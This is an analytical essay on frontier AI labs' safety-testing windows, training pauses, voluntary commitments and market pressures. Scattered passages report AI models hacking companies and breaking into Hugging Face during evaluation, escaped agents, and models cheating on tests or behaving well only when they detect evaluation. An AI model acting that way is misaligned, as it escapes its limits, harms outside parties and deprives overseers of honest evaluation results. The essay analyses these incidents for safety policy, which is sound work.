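Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling a six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project thinks the delay has a tiny effect on capabilities, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

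The estimate is so low because Anthropic is continuing its research. Staff can keep looking for better training methods and apply them when pretraining starts in January, which recovers much of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model behind the estimate is slightly too pessimistic about the delay.

Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the next one. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice throughout a period of very rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. So a two-week wait that recurs with every model could matter far more than a single six-week delay. These estimates come from a speculative model of future AI research and have wide ranges.

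If the delay set Anthropic's progress back by only a few days, it may not have cost much money. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, less than two weeks after they began trading. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors don't seem to have treated the delay as a serious loss. The lab in the earlier example released early because another month of testing would have cost it $250 million. A lab whose investors reward caution would have less reason to hurry.

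Some readers doubted the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend its computing power on their later training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be an egregious deception and that someone would probably expose it. Both points are reasonable. To tell whether the delay was real, an outsider would need to see Anthropic's training schedule from before the decision. The outside evaluators who now work inside the company might be able to check it.

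### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors will check.

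Amodei had asked for something similar in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the Accord advocates steps like those Anthropic had already taken by letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

An auditor could make it harder for a lab to skip a test it had promised, but that wouldn't help if the lab had promised only a week of testing. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who says outside testers can't change companies' behaviour on their own. Somebody also has to set standards for the measurements and require the company to fix what the testers find.

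### What the number of days leaves out

The likelihood that testers will find a problem matters more than how long they test, and it can rise as testing gets shorter or fall as testing gets longer.

Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of 10,000. Testers need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Twenty people who each try fifty prompts a day by hand would need a month. An automated system that does 1,000 runs an hour would need 30 hours. A lab that switched from the first method to the second could cut its testing window from a month to two days and be just as likely to catch this problem. OpenAI similarly argues in its 2025 framework that automated tests can keep up with more frequent releases while experts continue to study some questions in depth.

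But the calculation works only if testers can use the model as much as they need. According to Axios, they often share a single connection with other testing groups and quickly reach its usage limit. If five groups divided the 1,000 runs an hour equally, each would need more than six days to finish. If the lab doubled the limit, they could run twice as many tests before the same release date.

Automation also helps only with problems that someone has thought to test for and can detect automatically. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and notice when someone is evaluating them. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, 30,000 runs may reveal no more than 300 runs would.

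Some safety tests can't be done much faster. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out how much its models help with dangerous biology, but by the time such studies finish, the company already has more powerful models. Even six months might be too short for this kind of test.

Other tests are limited by money. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder hacking test that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished flaws. Buying information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. More testing time wouldn't help a tester who couldn't afford that.

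Labs can devote more resources to safety without testing for longer. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A lab with a fixed supply of computing power would have to cut the monitored work by about a sixth to run such a system, and that slowdown would not appear in a count of testing days.

Testers' accounts are also hard to weigh because labs give outsiders access voluntarily, and Chan says that evaluators therefore have to stay on good terms with the labs. A tester who complains in public risks losing access to the next model, so some may be keeping quiet about even shorter deadlines. On the other hand, reporters may hear mainly from the unhappiest testers, which would make the deadlines seem shorter than they typically are. It's impossible to say which effect is larger.

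### Is release still the right point for testing?

Axios quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, as writing that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable, misaligned model can already do damage while the lab is training or testing it.

The summer's incidents support this. The models that broke into Hugging Face were being evaluated, and OpenAI had deliberately left some of their safeguards off. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests while running without the safety monitoring that the public versions have. A longer wait before release would not have prevented the harm in either case, and might have increased the risk by leaving a dangerous model in a poorly secured test environment for longer.

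Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told reporters that models inside the labs often haven't gone through much safety testing. He also said that the tests published before a release may not represent the conditions in which the labs use the model. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* confirms part of this, saying that models in development may not have completed their safety and alignment training.

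Release still matters a lot for misuse. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack normally has to wait until the public can use the model, and then millions of people get access at about the same time. That is why Anthropic's decision to hold back new models until its misuse filters improve makes sense. Release is a good time to test whether strangers can abuse a model, though tests of whether it will break out of its test environment are better started earlier.

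Similarly, under OpenAI's 2025 framework, only a model at the "Critical" level needs adequate safeguards during development as well as before release.

Moving tests earlier would make testing windows harder to compare. Johnson reports that Anthropic has brought METR, SecureBio and Accenture into the company, with access to its models much like an employee's. Evaluators who watch a model throughout its training might know it for months, even if they see the final version only three days before release. This arrangement would look worse than the one for GPT-4 if a record counted only those three days, but counting every month would make it look good even if the evaluators found a serious problem the day before the lab released the model.

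### Before or after AI took off commercially?

The table sets the changes in testing and policy beside what was happening in the market.

| When | Testing and safety policy | The market |
|---|---|---|
| Until March 2023 | About six months for GPT-4 | ChatGPT launches partway through |
| May 2024 | About a week for some GPT-4o tests | Labs compete for chatbot users |
| October 2024 | Anthropic broadens its clause about rivals | Major coding agents are still months away |
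| April 2025 | Days for o3; OpenAI adds a clause about rivals | AI has recently become cheaper than a programmer for hour-long tasks |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its implied promise to pause | AI has overtaken professionals at self-contained office tasks |
| July 2026 | Some testers report days instead of weeks | Anthropic's revenue has just more than doubled in a quarter |
| August–October 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training twice | OpenAI and Anthropic release top models two days apart |
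| November 2026 | Anthropic delays pretraining and some releases | Anthropic has just sold shares to the public |

OpenAI was already hurrying its safety testing in May 2024, before AI could do an hour of programming reliably enough to be worth its cost. That crossover came in early 2025, so it does not explain why testing began to shorten. The change came after ChatGPT launched and alarmed Google, which fits the earlier finding that competition intensified well before AI overtook people at most paid work.

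This evidence is thin, though, because it comes from only three models from one company, and the figures come from different newspapers and may not cover the same tests. Many other things changed between 2023 and 2025, including how OpenAI trained its models and how many people it employed.

The second half of 2026, when OpenAI paused and Anthropic delayed its next model two months later, is harder to explain by competition alone. In September both companies were preparing to sell shares at valuations in the trillions, and *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported that they faced pressure to keep producing better models to justify those prices. If caution simply fell as AI became more valuable, this period should have had the shortest tests and no pauses.

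The two trends can coexist because they concern different stages. A lab might pause training after a frightening incident and still release the finished model quickly. OpenAI seems to have done something like this in August and September, when it held back its largest training run and released Astra within about two weeks of saying so.

### What else could explain the changes

Labs now release models more often, and this alone could shorten the testing period for each one. A lab that releases a model every two months could still test each for six months, but it would always have three models in testing, and everything it sold would be four months older than necessary. If it tests each for five days instead, it does 30 days of testing a year, compared with about 180 for a single release like GPT-4. OpenAI says it can now improve models without major new training runs, and a small improvement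 may reasonably need less testing than a new model. But competition is probably one reason labs release models more often, so release frequency doesn't entirely replace competition as an explanation for shorter testing.

Incidents explain the pauses better than the market does. Both of OpenAI's pauses came within weeks of an incident. Anthropic says its pretraining delay wasn't a response to any incident of its own, but Amodei (2026) had already argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in and partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. Greater capability may therefore make companies more eager to release a model, because it is more profitable, and more willing to pause, because an accident would be more alarming.

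Public pressure was rising at the same time. In September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) linked OpenAI's new caution to resignations, widely shared warnings from former researchers and the disclosures about escaped agents. Sam Altman had told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Johnson describes the November midterm elections as partly a backlash against AI. A lab that wanted to avoid strict laws had good reason to show restraint before the new Congress met in January.

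Siddiqui also mentions a shortage of computing power as a factor. Astra was using so much that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A lab without enough chips to serve more customers loses less revenue if it is cautious and delays its next model.

Regulation may have affected what labs wrote down more than how long they spent testing. When the Financial Times published its story in 2025, labs had made only voluntary commitments. By May 2026, OpenAI was publishing a separate framework explaining how its practices met legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later, testers still told Axios that they had only days to test models. The new rules require companies to assess and report their risks, but a company can do this quickly if its tests are quick.
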